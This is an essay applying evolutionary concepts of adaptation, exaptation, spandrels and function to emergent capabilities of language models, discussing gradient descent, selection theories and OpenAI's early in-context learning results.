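# Emergent AI capabilities as adaptations, exaptations or by-products, and whether they have functions

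## Adaptations, exaptations, by-products and emergent capabilities

In evolutionary biology, an adaptation is a trait that natural selection spread or kept because of the effect it now has. An exaptation is a trait that now has a useful effect, but selection did not originally favour it for that effect. A by-product, or spandrel, is a trait that arose as a consequence of something else and that selection never favoured for itself. Biologists often cannot tell which of these a trait is by looking at a living animal, because the difference lies in the trait's history.

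Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar problem. Developers first train them to predict text, and the trained models can also translate, write programs, do arithmetic and pick up new tasks from a few examples, though nobody programmed these abilities individually. For each ability, we can ask whether training favoured it for what it does, whether it arose as a side effect of something else, and whether later training or use co-opted it. The answers bear on whether the ability has a function, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, or merely does something that people find useful.

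### Spandrels

The word "spandrel" comes from architecture. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, by the evolutionary biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979), describes the dome of St Mark's in Venice, which rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, and the dome has four of these. Mosaicists filled each one with an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher, who stands for one of the four biblical rivers. Any dome set on rounded arches leaves these triangles, and the artists used the space that was there, though the pictures fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect made the triangles to hold them.

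Gould and Lewontin used the comparison to criticize biologists' habit of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one by what it is good for. They argued that this confuses a trait's current use with why it originated. *Tyrannosaurus* no doubt used its tiny front legs for something, and a museum in Boston suggested on a label that they helped the animal get up. But its ancestors had longer front legs, and the shrinking may simply have accompanied the growth of the head and hind limbs.

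Two of their alternatives to adaptation matter most for trained networks. The first is that selection for one feature can bring another with it. For example, some mites, flies and beetles reproduce while still larvae, and their juvenile form is mainly a by-product of selection for a fast turnover of generations. The second is that a part that exists because of architecture, development or history can later acquire a use, as the triangles did. The later use does not explain why the part exists, just as, they remarked, finding that blushing is an adaptation would not explain why blood is red.

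Gould and Lewontin also wanted colleagues to test their explanations rather than just offer plausible stories. The biologist Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was out foraging, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, their own mates, but they were less aggressive later. Barash took this for an adaptation against being cuckolded, since that danger ends once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might just have recognised the same dummy. Barash could have distinguished the two explanations by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

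They also warn against choosing the wrong units of analysis. The human chin looks like a single thing, but it results from the interaction of two growth fields of the jaw, so a biologist who asks what the chin is for has wrongly assumed that it is a separate trait. Lists of model capabilities carry the same risk. "Three-digit addition" is the name of a test that people wrote, and it may not correspond to any one mechanism in a network.

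The philosopher Daniel Dennett later objected that builders can fill the corners under a dome in more than one way, so the triangles of San Marco were a design choice. Even if he is right about the church, the category of by-products is still valid. But his objection does show that anyone who calls a feature an unavoidable consequence needs to argue that it was unavoidable.

### Functions and effects

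Three years after the spandrels paper, Gould returned to the subject with the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba in *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982). They observed that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection built for their present role and for any feature that now helps its bearer survive and reproduce, whatever its origin. They reserved "adaptation" for the first kind, proposed "aptation" for all currently useful features, and divided these as follows.

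| How the trait came by its present use | Name of the trait | Name for what it does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection shaped it for that use | Adaptation | Function | Feathers as insulation |
| Natural selection shaped it for another use, and the present use came later | Exaptation | Effect | Feathers in flight |
| Natural selection did not directly shape it, and the present use came later | Exaptation | Effect | Open seams in the skull at a mammal's birth |

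Feathers illustrate the first two rows. Gould and Vrba took the following scenario from other palaeontologists, without vouching for its truth. *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest bird known to them, was thoroughly covered in feathers but could probably manage only the simplest flight. This suggests that selection first favoured feathers because they kept an ancestor warm. If so, feathers are an adaptation for insulation, and insulating is their function.

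Larger feathers along the arms may next have helped the animal catch insects, and feathered arms were used for flight only after that. The basic design of the feather is an exaptation for flight, because selection had already produced it for a different use. Biologists call this change of use co-option. A co-opted trait rarely suits its new use perfectly, and selection went on to change feathers, bones and nerves in ways that improved flight. These changes are secondary adaptations and, like the original adaptations, they have functions. A modern wing therefore combines exaptations and adaptations, so whether it is an adaptation depends on which aspect of the wing and which use is meant. The black heron of Africa also uses its wings for fishing. It stretches them forward over shallow water and hunts fish in their shade. Its wings do not seem to differ from those of close relatives without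 the habit, so Gould and Vrba count the wing as an exaptation for shading and the inherited posture as an adaptation for fishing.

Feathers can't illustrate the bottom row, since selection shaped them from the start, so Gould and Vrba took an example from Darwin. Young mammals have open seams between their skull bones, which ease birth and may be indispensable for it. Young birds and reptiles have the seams too, though they only have to climb out of a broken egg. Darwin inferred that the seams arose from the "laws of growth" and that mammals later came to benefit from them.

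The external genitals of female spotted hyenas show how hard it can be to tell an adaptation from a by-product. They look almost exactly like those of males, and clan members inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Kruuk concluded that the female anatomy evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested instead that selection had favoured large, dominant females with high levels of androgens (male sex hormones), and that the anatomy was an automatic result. In support of this, Racey and Skinner reported in 1979 that androgen levels did not differ between the sexes in spotted hyenas, while in the two related species, whose females have neither the dominance nor the anatomy, females had much lower levels than males. But Gould and Vrba admitted that selection for the greeting could instead have raised androgen levels, with dominance as the by-product, so a shared hormonal cause does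 not show which trait selection favoured.

The last distinction in the table is between functions and effects. "Adaptations have functions; exaptations have effects," Gould and Vrba wrote, following the biologist George Williams, who had reserved the word "function" for the workings of adaptations. The rule applies however useful a trait is. Even if a mammal could not give birth without the open seams, easing birth would still be only an effect of them. Gould and Vrba knew that the rule has large consequences for the human brain. They thought that selection built the brain for some set of uses, and that most of what it now does to help people survive is exaptation. By the rule, most of these activities have effects but no functions. One can accept that conclusion or take it as a reason to doubt the rule.

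Under Gould and Vrba's rule, whether a language model's ability has a function would depend wholly on the model's training history. The ability would have a function if training favoured it for what it does, but if it arose as a by-product it would have only effects, however widely people used it. The rule is a proposal about how to use the word "function", however, and philosophers have defended other accounts that lead to different conclusions.

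### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced terms in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) for distinguishing traits that selection favoured for themselves from traits it merely carried along. Sober (2008), *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines them briefly. There is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, whatever the cause of the difference. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

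Sober uses a child's toy to illustrate the difference between "selection of" and "selection for". Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes the toy as a stack of four platforms with holes that get narrower towards the base. Balls of several sizes and colours start on the top platform, and after a good shake only the smallest, which happen to be green, have reached the bottom. There was selection of green balls, since the small balls and the green balls are the same ones, but the selection was for smallness, because the balls fell through due to their size and not their colour.

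In the biological version, hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, and every animal that has one trait has the other. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both traits spread. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that a mindless process cannot select for one of two traits that always occur together. Sober (2010), *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that experimenters can separate the two even where nature never has. They could muffle the sound and leave the pumping, or stop the pumping and leave the sound, and see which change harms the animal. The result would reveal a causal fact that was true before the experiment. Geneticists use the same method when they knock out one of two linked genes.

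Sober uses this to give a more exact definition of adaptation than the one in the table. A trait is an adaptation for doing X if it evolved because it was selected for, and it was selected for because it caused organisms to do X. A claim that a trait is an adaptation for X therefore needs evidence both that the trait caused organisms to do X and that doing X caused the trait to spread.

Luque objects to the toy as a general picture of selection because it works as a sieve. He proposes a game in which each blue ball produces two copies of itself per generation, each red ball produces one, and no ball dies. By the seventh generation there are 547 blue balls and 53 red ones. There was selection for being blue but not for size, which was the same in all the balls. So the distinction between "selection of" and "selection for" does not depend on elimination. This helps in applying the distinction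 to neural networks, because training usually changes one set of numbers repeatedly rather than selecting among finished networks.

### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start out random, so the output is random at first.

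Pretraining supplies the model with huge amounts of text and compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually follow. The penalty for one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half costs about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. The average of these penalties is the training loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens in the text)

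Here N is the number of predictions, and the sum runs over all of them. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, programmers specify how the network learns from data but not how it produces the right output. For example, they do not write into the code that apples grow on trees.

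A pretrained model continues text but is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers add post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model further on requests paired with good responses. In preference training, people or other models compare responses, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Developers also use task rewards, where a program checks an answer, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and training reinforces whatever outputs led to correct answers. Each stage changes the weights and has its own measure of success.

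In-context learning happens after all this, or between the stages, while the weights stay fixed. The model improves at a task because of material in the prompt, the text that a user supplies. A prompt might read:

> The soup was cold: blue
> The staff could not have been kinder: red
> We waited an hour for a table: blue
> Best bread in town:

A capable model continues with "red". Its training data probably contains no restaurant reviews that use "red" for praise and "blue" for complaint, so the mapping has to come from the three examples. Without them, the model would have no basis for choosing either colour. Copying is a simpler form. If an unusual surname appears early in a document and its first syllable appears again later, the model can complete the name from the earlier passage. It does this in part through components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current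 token and predict what followed it. Researchers contrast both with in-weights learning, where the model answers from information stored in its weights during training, as when it completes "The capital of France is".

### Two senses of "emergent"

People call in-context learning an emergent capability, which can mean two things. It can mean that developers did not specify the capability but found it by trying the model. CSET describes such abilities as "discovered, not designed". It can also mean that the capability appeared suddenly and unpredictably as developers built larger models and trained them on more data. An unspecified ability can improve gradually, and one that developers hoped for can appear suddenly. From here on, "emergent" means only that developers did not specify the capability.

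In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them then at Google, supported the claim that capabilities emerge suddenly by collecting tasks on which small models failed and large ones abruptly succeeded. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures for three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that the jumps came from the scoring, which counted a sum as right only if every digit was right. With partial credit for single digits, the improvement was smooth. If a model gets each of three digits right independently, raising its accuracy per digit from 50% to 90% raises its rate of fully correct answers from about 13% to 73%. CSET notes that Wei and colleagues had foreseen this possibility, that all-or-nothing scores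 are often the ones that matter in practice, and that the smoother measures came only after the jumps were known. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claims about emergence in language models: sharp improvement with scale, abilities for which nobody specifically trained the model, and internal "world models" that form during next-token prediction, such as a representation of the board in a network trained only on Othello moves. They consider the evidence incomplete for all three.

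Neither side of that dispute asked whether training favours an ability for what it does. The curve of performance against model size doesn't distinguish useful traits from useless ones, because a useful trait may appear quickly once all the parts it needs are in place, and a useless one may grow gradually alongside something else.

The broader sense of "emergent" does not separate these categories either. CSET says that every ability of a neural network is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm. If so, the word applies equally to abilities that help the network predict and to abilities that don't. Krakauer and colleagues, who want to keep "emergence" for cases where a network forms compact internal variables that explain its behaviour, point to a more useful contrast. Squeezing a quartz crystal produces a voltage, and that property was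 never "a target of design, learning, or selection". An ability of a language model might be like that, or training on language might have implicitly programmed the ability into the network, a possibility they take seriously for arithmetic.

### Three senses of "untargeted"

People are tempted to call emergent capabilities by-products in large part because they think nobody was aiming at them. "Nobody was aiming at them" can mean at least three things.

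Calling a capability a by-product can mean that the developers did not intend it. But their intentions can change while training stays the same. Suppose a company discovers that its model can learn from examples in the prompt, then trains a second model by the same procedure in the hope of getting the ability again. The ability was unintended in the first model and intended in the second, yet it arose in the same way in both. So a lack of intention cannot be what makes a capability a by-product of training.

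Calling a capability "untargeted" can mean that the training objective does not specify it. The pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token. It has no separate term for grammar, arithmetic, geography or learning from examples, so almost everything interesting about a language model is untargeted in this sense. The same is true of the traits of organisms. Natural selection favours whatever raises survival and reproduction, and no part of that process contains a description of a heart. Hearts are still adaptations for pumping blood, because pumping blood helped animals survive and reproduce.

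Finally, calling a capability untargeted can mean that it does not contribute to a lower loss. The network would have predicted its training text just as well without it, if everything else had stayed the same. Such a capability resembles the thumping of the heart or the green of the balls. It may be present in every well-trained network and extremely useful to somebody, but something else that training favoured has to explain its presence. Only a capability that is untargeted in this sense is a by-product of training.

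Copying shows how much these senses can differ. A model's developers may never have thought about copying, and it is not specified in the loss. But documents repeat names and phrases, so a network that can copy them gives the right tokens higher probabilities, which lowers its loss. To the extent that this happens in the training text, copying is not a by-product, even if nobody intended it.

Whether an ability counts as contributing also depends on the stage of training. An ability that did nothing to lower the loss in pretraining may earn rewards in post-training, which can then strengthen it for what it does. It would have begun as a by-product and undergone secondary adaptation, like a biological structure that selection improves after co-option. The classification also depends on how the ability is described. A mechanism that completes repeated surnames may also help with a prompt that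 pairs reviews with colours. Even if completing surnames lowered the loss, that does not show that training favoured the mechanism for handling such prompts.

A capability can contribute to lower loss without being an adaptation. Under Sober's definition, it must also be there because of that contribution. Biologists can usually show this for a trait by pointing to a population in which some individuals had the trait, others lacked it, and the difference affected how many offspring they left. A single network in training has no such population, and it is disputed whether repeated small changes to its weights can explain the capability's presence in the same way.

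## Whether gradient training selects for effects

Training makes small changes to a network's weights. Whether these changes count as selection depends on what determines each one and on whether selection requires a population.

### The update rule

Write θ for the full list of weights and L for the training loss. Plain gradient descent repeats one instruction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L is a list with one entry per weight. The entry for weight i, written gᵢ, is the slope of the loss along that weight, meaning how fast the loss rises as the weight increases while the others stay fixed. The learning rate η is a small positive number the developers choose. The rule lowers a weight with a positive slope, raises one with a negative slope, and leaves one with zero slope unchanged.

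For a small step, the change in the loss is roughly the sum, over all weights, of slope times movement:

ΔL ≈ Σ gᵢΔθᵢ

Under plain gradient descent, each movement Δθᵢ equals −ηgᵢ, so each weight's term in the sum is −ηgᵢ². A square is never negative, so no term raises the estimated loss. Each weight changes because of its own local effect on the loss, not because a neighbouring weight is useful or because the developers would like the model to know grammar. The effect is local because the slope is for a tiny movement from the weight's present value with the other weights held fixed, whereas in training they all move at once.

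In a network with a single weight w and the loss L = ½(w − 1)², the loss is lowest at w = 1 and its slope is w − 1. If training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of η = 0.5, the slope is −1, so the first step moves w to 0.5. The slope is then −0.5, so the second step moves w to 0.75. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and then to about 0.031. The first-order approximation predicts that the first step will lower the loss by 0.5, but the actual drop is 0.375 because the slope becomes gentler along the way.

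### Loss Change Allocation

In practice, developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of the data, and they often add momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next one. Suppose a weight's slope over the whole training set is 0.2, but the estimate from one batch is −0.1. With η = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.05 and its term is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, so the movement increases the loss.

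In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how often this happens. Their method, Loss Change Allocation, multiplies each weight's movement at each step by its slope on the whole training set. A weight "helped" if the product is negative and "hurt" if it is positive. Since the simple product exaggerates the change in loss, they used an average of the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle four times. For the first step of the one-weight network, the three slopes are −1, −0.75 and −0.5, so the average is −0.75 and the calculated drop is exactly 0.375. The correction mattered far more in their networks, where the uncorrected sum overstated the total fall in loss by 75% in the best case and by over 4,000% in the worst. The corrected sum came within 0.3%.

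They trained four small image classifiers, with between 84,000 and 1.4 million weights, on handwritten digits or on small photographs in ten classes. In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss helped to reduce it. No group of weights helped reliably, and a typical weight helped about half the time. In one photograph network, the weights reversed direction about every seven steps. Momentum carried a weight past the point where the loss was lowest, so its movement began to raise the loss before it swung back. Momentum was not the only cause, since only 54% of the weights helped in a digit network trained without it. Enlarging the batch to a tenth of the training data raised the share of weights that helped in one photograph network from about 51% to 56%.

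The result that every change lowers the loss holds for the formula but not for actual training steps. The batch slope still equals the true slope on average, so the steps are slightly biased towards lowering the loss. Over a great many steps, this bias produces a trained network. The noise need not count against an analogy with natural selection, which is also biased but noisy, since even a well-adapted animal can die by chance.

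In ten runs of one network trained on photographs, the first and last layers each raised the loss in total over the whole of training, while all the others lowered it. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates came too late. When they reduced its momentum, which gave recent gradients more weight, the last layer lowered the loss instead, but neighbouring layers began to raise it. In another experiment, they froze the last layer at its random starting values, and the network ended up with a lower loss than usual.

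Loss Change Allocation gives that frozen layer no credit because the layer never moves, yet every prediction passes through it. The method records which movements lowered the loss, so it does not measure what each part of the finished network does.

Researchers can relate the method's results more closely to particular abilities by adding up the credit by neuron and by type of example. Lan and colleagues found a neuron in the first layer of a digit network whose helpful changes were mostly for the digit 0, and another whose helpful changes were concentrated on 0 and 8. This ties changes in one identifiable part to one kind of success, which is the kind of evidence needed to claim selection for an effect. In a language model, researchers could similarly separate the loss on, for example, repeated phrases from the loss on everything else. Lan and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so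 their percentages may not carry over to language models.

### A quantity that comes along

Suppose the program that trains the one-weight network also prints w² on a screen. As w goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.75, the printed number rises from 0 to 0.25 to 0.5625. The loss contains no term for w², and the printout doesn't influence any training step, although someone who watched only the screen might think training was designed to increase the number. If an engineer made the program print w³ instead, or unplugged the screen, w would take the same values.

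A different starting point shows this without any tampering. From w = 2, the same rule takes w to 1.5 and then 1.25. The loss passes through exactly the same values as before, but the printed number falls from 4 to 2.25 to about 1.56. If we assume for now that training is a kind of selection, then in Sober's terms the first run involved selection of larger values of w² but not selection for them.

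An emergent capability could be like the printout. A language model produces some response to every possible prompt, including kinds that never occur in its training data. Its responses to such prompts change whenever the weights change, and may do so in a regular and useful direction, even though no gradient ever depended on them.

The program calculated the slope of the loss along w and moved w. For positive w, the same loss can also be written in terms of u = w², as ½(√u − 1)², but a program that calculated the slope along u and moved u would take different steps. From w = 0.5, for example, it would take w to about 0.71 instead of 0.75. So there is a fact about which quantity the process responds to. That fact is much harder to establish for a real capability, because people describe capabilities in English and the process responds to weights.

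Which properties are by-products also depends on the exact objective. Many developers use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero. In the one-weight network, this amounts to adding a small multiple of w² to the loss. Then w² does influence training, and training pushes it down.

### Whether there is a population

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) repeats a well-known counterexample: a leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons everyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning repairers is surely not the leak's function. A theory on which the products of training have functions must also imply that hearts have functions and that leaks of this kind don't.

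Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, does this with the generalized selected-effects theory he published in 2017. On this theory, a trait's function is an activity that contributed to the trait's differential reproduction or retention within a population. Including retention extends the theory beyond natural selection. In a developing muscle, for example, several nerve endings first connect to the same fibre, and then all but one withdraw. The remaining connection has not reproduced, but whatever it did to outlast the others can be its function.

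The population requirement excludes the leak because it did not outlast any rival leaks. Garson also requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances. Hard pebbles on a beach last longer than soft ones, but a pebble's hardness doesn't affect how long its neighbours last, so the pebbles are not a population and their hardness has no function. Without this condition, there would be functions almost everywhere that some things outlast others.

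Some of biologists' own equations look so much like the update rule that the question might seem settled. As *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out, Russell Lande's equation for evolution under selection is literally gradient ascent:

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

Here z̄ is the list of average trait values in a population, W̄ is average fitness, and G describes the heritable variation between individuals. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) similarly finds that the "natural gradient", a rescaled gradient used in some optimization methods, also appears in natural selection. But if individuals do not differ, G is zero and the population does not evolve, whereas gradient descent changes a single network whenever η is positive and the slope is not zero. Steven Frank has derived a more general law that covers natural selection, gradient descent and Bayesian updating (revising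 probabilities in light of evidence). Few people would call Bayesian updating selection, so fitting this law is not enough to make gradient descent a form of selection.

Gradient descent can also be compared with a procedure that tries out variants. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a single network whose weights mutate at random. The procedure accepts or rejects each mutation with a probability that depends on the resulting loss. For very small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise added. The noise averages out over many runs, leaving plain gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones. The paper concludes that a population is unnecessary.

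The mutation procedure and gradient descent can follow the same average path through the weights, but Garson could still distinguish them. In the mutation procedure, the old network and the mutated one compete for a single place, and one loses. Gradient descent calculates what small changes would do and then makes one set of changes, so there are never any losers. If functions depend on history, as Garson thinks, this difference could determine whether a procedure confers functions. One may reasonably question why functions should depend on whether a computer briefly stored some rejected numbers. The equivalence also doesn't extend to every training method. *Direct From Darwin* describes evolutionary algorithms that turn into stochastic gradient descent in a limit, but they cannot reproduce Adam, a more elaborate method whose variants are common in training language models.

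*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, though not of natural selection. It considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, so the variation is not random, and replies that counting biased search as cumulative selection does little harm. That seems right, since a breeder who could induce helpful mutations would still be selecting if she then kept some animals and not others. To meet Garson's requirement, training must likewise keep something at the expense of something else.

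The weights themselves are one candidate. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as abundant variation, and gradient descent as a process that amplifies beneficial patterns and diminishes others. The weights do affect one another, as in the experiment where an improvement in the last layer made its neighbours hurt performance. But individual weights are poor candidates because none takes another's place in the network, and training ends with as many weights as it began with. A weight that changes from 0.1 to 0.3 has not outlasted a competitor.

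Competing subnetworks are more promising candidates for selection. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) likens training to genetic programming, in which a computer breeds programs. On this view, gradient steps evaluate a network's features and select useful ones by strengthening the paths that carry them.

A small example shows how that could produce real competition. Suppose a network is trained to output 1 by summing two paths. Path A carries a signal of 1 and path B a signal of 0.5. Each signal passes through two weights, whose product is the path's strength. All four weights start at 0.1, so both paths start with a strength of 0.01, and training takes very small steps. Each path then grows in proportion to its current strength and its signal, much as two strains of bacteria grow in proportion to their numbers and their rates of division. The growth of both paths also depends on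 the same remaining error, which shrinks as the output approaches 1. Path A ends with a strength of about 0.95 and path B with about 0.10, although path B would have reached 2 on its own.

Path A thus held path B back because it was better at reducing the error. That comes close to differential retention in a population whose members interact. But path B did not disappear, and in a large network many paths share weights, so the boundaries between competitors may be arbitrary. To find out whether a particular capability won such a contest, researchers would have to identify the rival mechanisms in the network and test whether one grew at the expense of the others because of the effect in question.

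Training runs are a clearer case of selection, because developers often train several networks with different settings and keep the best. Lan and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tried learning rates between 0.0005 and 1 and adjusted them according to accuracy on data held back from training. The runs are distinct, developers keep some and discard others, and a better rival reduces a run's chances of being kept. However, this selection explains only what differs between the runs. If every run can copy repeated text, choosing among them doesn't explain why the chosen network can copy. Successive models can also form a population over a longer period, because developers carry designs and data from one generation to the next, but the same limit applies.

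### Learning without a population

The philosopher Nicholas Shea excludes the gas leak differently. He lists particular processes that can stabilise a feature because of its effects, rather than looking for one condition that all functions share. The list includes natural selection and learning from feedback, but not the process that stabilises the gas leak. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it equips organisms to bring about outcomes reliably in varied conditions.

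In one of Shea's examples, people wear prism goggles, which shift everything they see to one side. At first they miss when they reach for a target, but over repeated attempts they adjust until they hit it again. The results of earlier attempts help explain their new way of reaching, and this explanation does not seem to require a population of rival reaches. A network's training looks similar, since errors in its output lead to corrections to its weights.

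Butlin applies this idea to machine learning. He describes training as preserving combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifying those that have the wrong ones. His example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in the network may come to be correlated with pictures of pandas. Weights that lead from that pattern to the answer "panda" then tend to survive training because the answer is usually correct. On Butlin's account, the function of a stabilised feature is to produce the effect that caused training to stabilise it. He grants that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, since natural selection changes how common traits are in a population while learning changes the features of one system. He adds that learning processes themselves come from evolution or design and so have functions of their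 own. (Ruth Millikan's theory of derived functions makes more of that connection.)

Butlin's description needs some care, because training can preserve a weight that has no effects. In the simplest digit network that Lan and colleagues trained, about a fifth of the weights had no effect on the loss at a typical step, mostly because they were attached to pixels that are blank in every image. Their slopes are zero, so training leaves them alone, just as it leaves w alone once it has reached 1. But only w stays where it is because of its effects. If we change w from 1 to 0.8, the next step brings it back to 0.9, whereas training doesn't reverse a change to a weight attached to a blank pixel.

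A deeper objection to treating gradient descent as this kind of history is that past success cannot explain its updates. A trait spreads by natural selection because earlier instances of it did something useful, but in the one-weight network, w moves to 0.5 before any network with w = 0.5 has existed. The best reply is that natural selection does not explain the first appearance of a mutation either. Once a mechanism has partly formed and begun to lower the loss, what it does affects all later gradients, which extend it, repair it or leave it in place. So its effects can explain why it grew and lasted, even if they cannot explain how it began.

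Rosa Cao describes a related proposal that doesn't appeal to history, on which a trait's function is whatever it is currently under selection pressure to do. The idea extends to learning. The disturbance test fits it well, because the pressure on a weight is the slope that would push it back if it were disturbed. But developers normally stop changing a model's weights before releasing it. If functions require present pressure, it is unclear why the released model would still have them. Butlin's historical account avoids this problem, and he states that a system can keep the status it gained from learning after it stops learning.

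Butlin's main purpose is to separate functions from goals, and here the type of training matters. AlexNet learned by supervised learning. After each picture it received the correct answer, and its own answer had no influence on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its outputs help determine its next input. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. It estimates the value Q of each action in each state, meaning the total reward that it can expect to follow, and it corrects the estimate by this error:

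R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward but leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimate for the first action is 4, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up. The system learns to take the action because of the later rewards it makes possible. Butlin argues that this kind of training gives a system goals and makes it an agent, while supervised learning gives functions to features of the system but does not give the system goals.

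Butlin classes the pretraining of language models as supervised learning. The next word in the training text is the correct answer, and the model's guess does not affect the text that follows. So a pretrained model can have parts with functions but is not an agent. When people use it to write, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it did not learn that way. Butlin thinks a language model could learn to produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its inputs during training and it had some way to evaluate sequences. Post-training that rewards complete answers appears to meet both requirements. If so, it could strengthen a line of written reasoning because that line leads to a correct answer several hundred words later, rather than because it predicts the next word of somebody else's text.

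### If gradient descent is not selection

If Garson is right to require a population, and networks in training don't contain one, then the ability to copy repeated text is not an adaptation, however much it lowers the loss. Strictly speaking, it isn't a by-product either, because a by-product comes along with something else that selection favoured, and there was no selection. People who dismiss in-context learning as a by-product of next-token prediction must therefore assume that training is a selection process, as must people who call it an adaptation.

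The contrast between w and w² does not depend on the word "selection", however. We can still ask whether training built or kept a capability because of its effect on the loss, or whether the capability merely changed along with something else that affected the loss. Experimenters can investigate this by changing the training data so that the capability no longer helps and seeing whether it still appears. Anyone who objects to calling gradient descent selection can take "adaptation" in a single network to mean a capability that training built or kept because of its effect on the loss.

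Whether a capability has a function depends more on the choice of theory. For Garson, gradient training gives a capability a function only if the mechanism behind it outcompeted rival mechanisms in the same network. Developers' selection among runs or models could also provide functions, but only for effects that influenced which ones they kept. For Shea and Butlin, a capability has a function if feedback stabilised it because of its effect. They can say that copying has a function if it became established because it improved predictions, even in a network that never contained a rival mechanism.

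Neither side gives a function to anything like the printed w². The same goes for a mechanism whose weights stayed at their random starting values, because training never built, repaired or strengthened it. Training may still have shaped the parts that feed information into such a mechanism and use its output, and those parts could have functions.

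## How in-context learning lowers the training loss

Researchers at OpenAI expected something very like in-context learning to emerge, because they thought it would help a model predict text. It still has a reputation as an accident of scale. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) states that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could adapt to a task from a prompt alone, and that this ability was "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". The pretraining loss indeed has no separate term for it, but the OpenAI researchers had already published their expectation.

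### What OpenAI's researchers expected

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-weight predecessor of the larger GPT-3. They speculated that a large enough language model would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in text "in order to better predict" that text.

Radford and colleagues reasoned that a general system has to estimate the probability of an output given both an input and a task, p(output | input, task). A piece of text can contain all three, for example an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French translation. Supervised training on translation would penalise the model only for its predictions of the French words, whereas pretraining penalises it for its predictions of every token, including the French words. They concluded that a model that predicted the whole sequence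 as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. They admitted that real training might not get close to this ideal, and in their preliminary experiments models learned tasks much more slowly this way than with explicit supervision.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" gives examples of translation between English and French that occur naturally in GPT-2's training data, some 8 million web documents. In one, a speaker who dislikes the word "perfume" says that the French "parfum" is somewhat better. A model that can translate "perfume" gives "parfum" a higher probability, which lowers its loss on that text.

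Radford and colleagues already put examples into GPT-2's prompts. To make it translate, they gave it pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, then a new sentence and another equals sign. It scored 5 from English to French and 11.5 from French to English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The best system trained without paired translations reached 33.5. GPT-2's result surprised them because they had tried to remove all non-English pages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text.

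By the following year, the expectation had become a hypothesis to test. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, noted that loss fell smoothly as models grew and thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly too. They trained eight models, from 125 million weights up to the 175 billion of GPT-3, and tested them with an instruction alone, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. These are some of GPT-3's scores, as percentages of correct answers:

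| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| General-knowledge questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Removing stray symbols from inside a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
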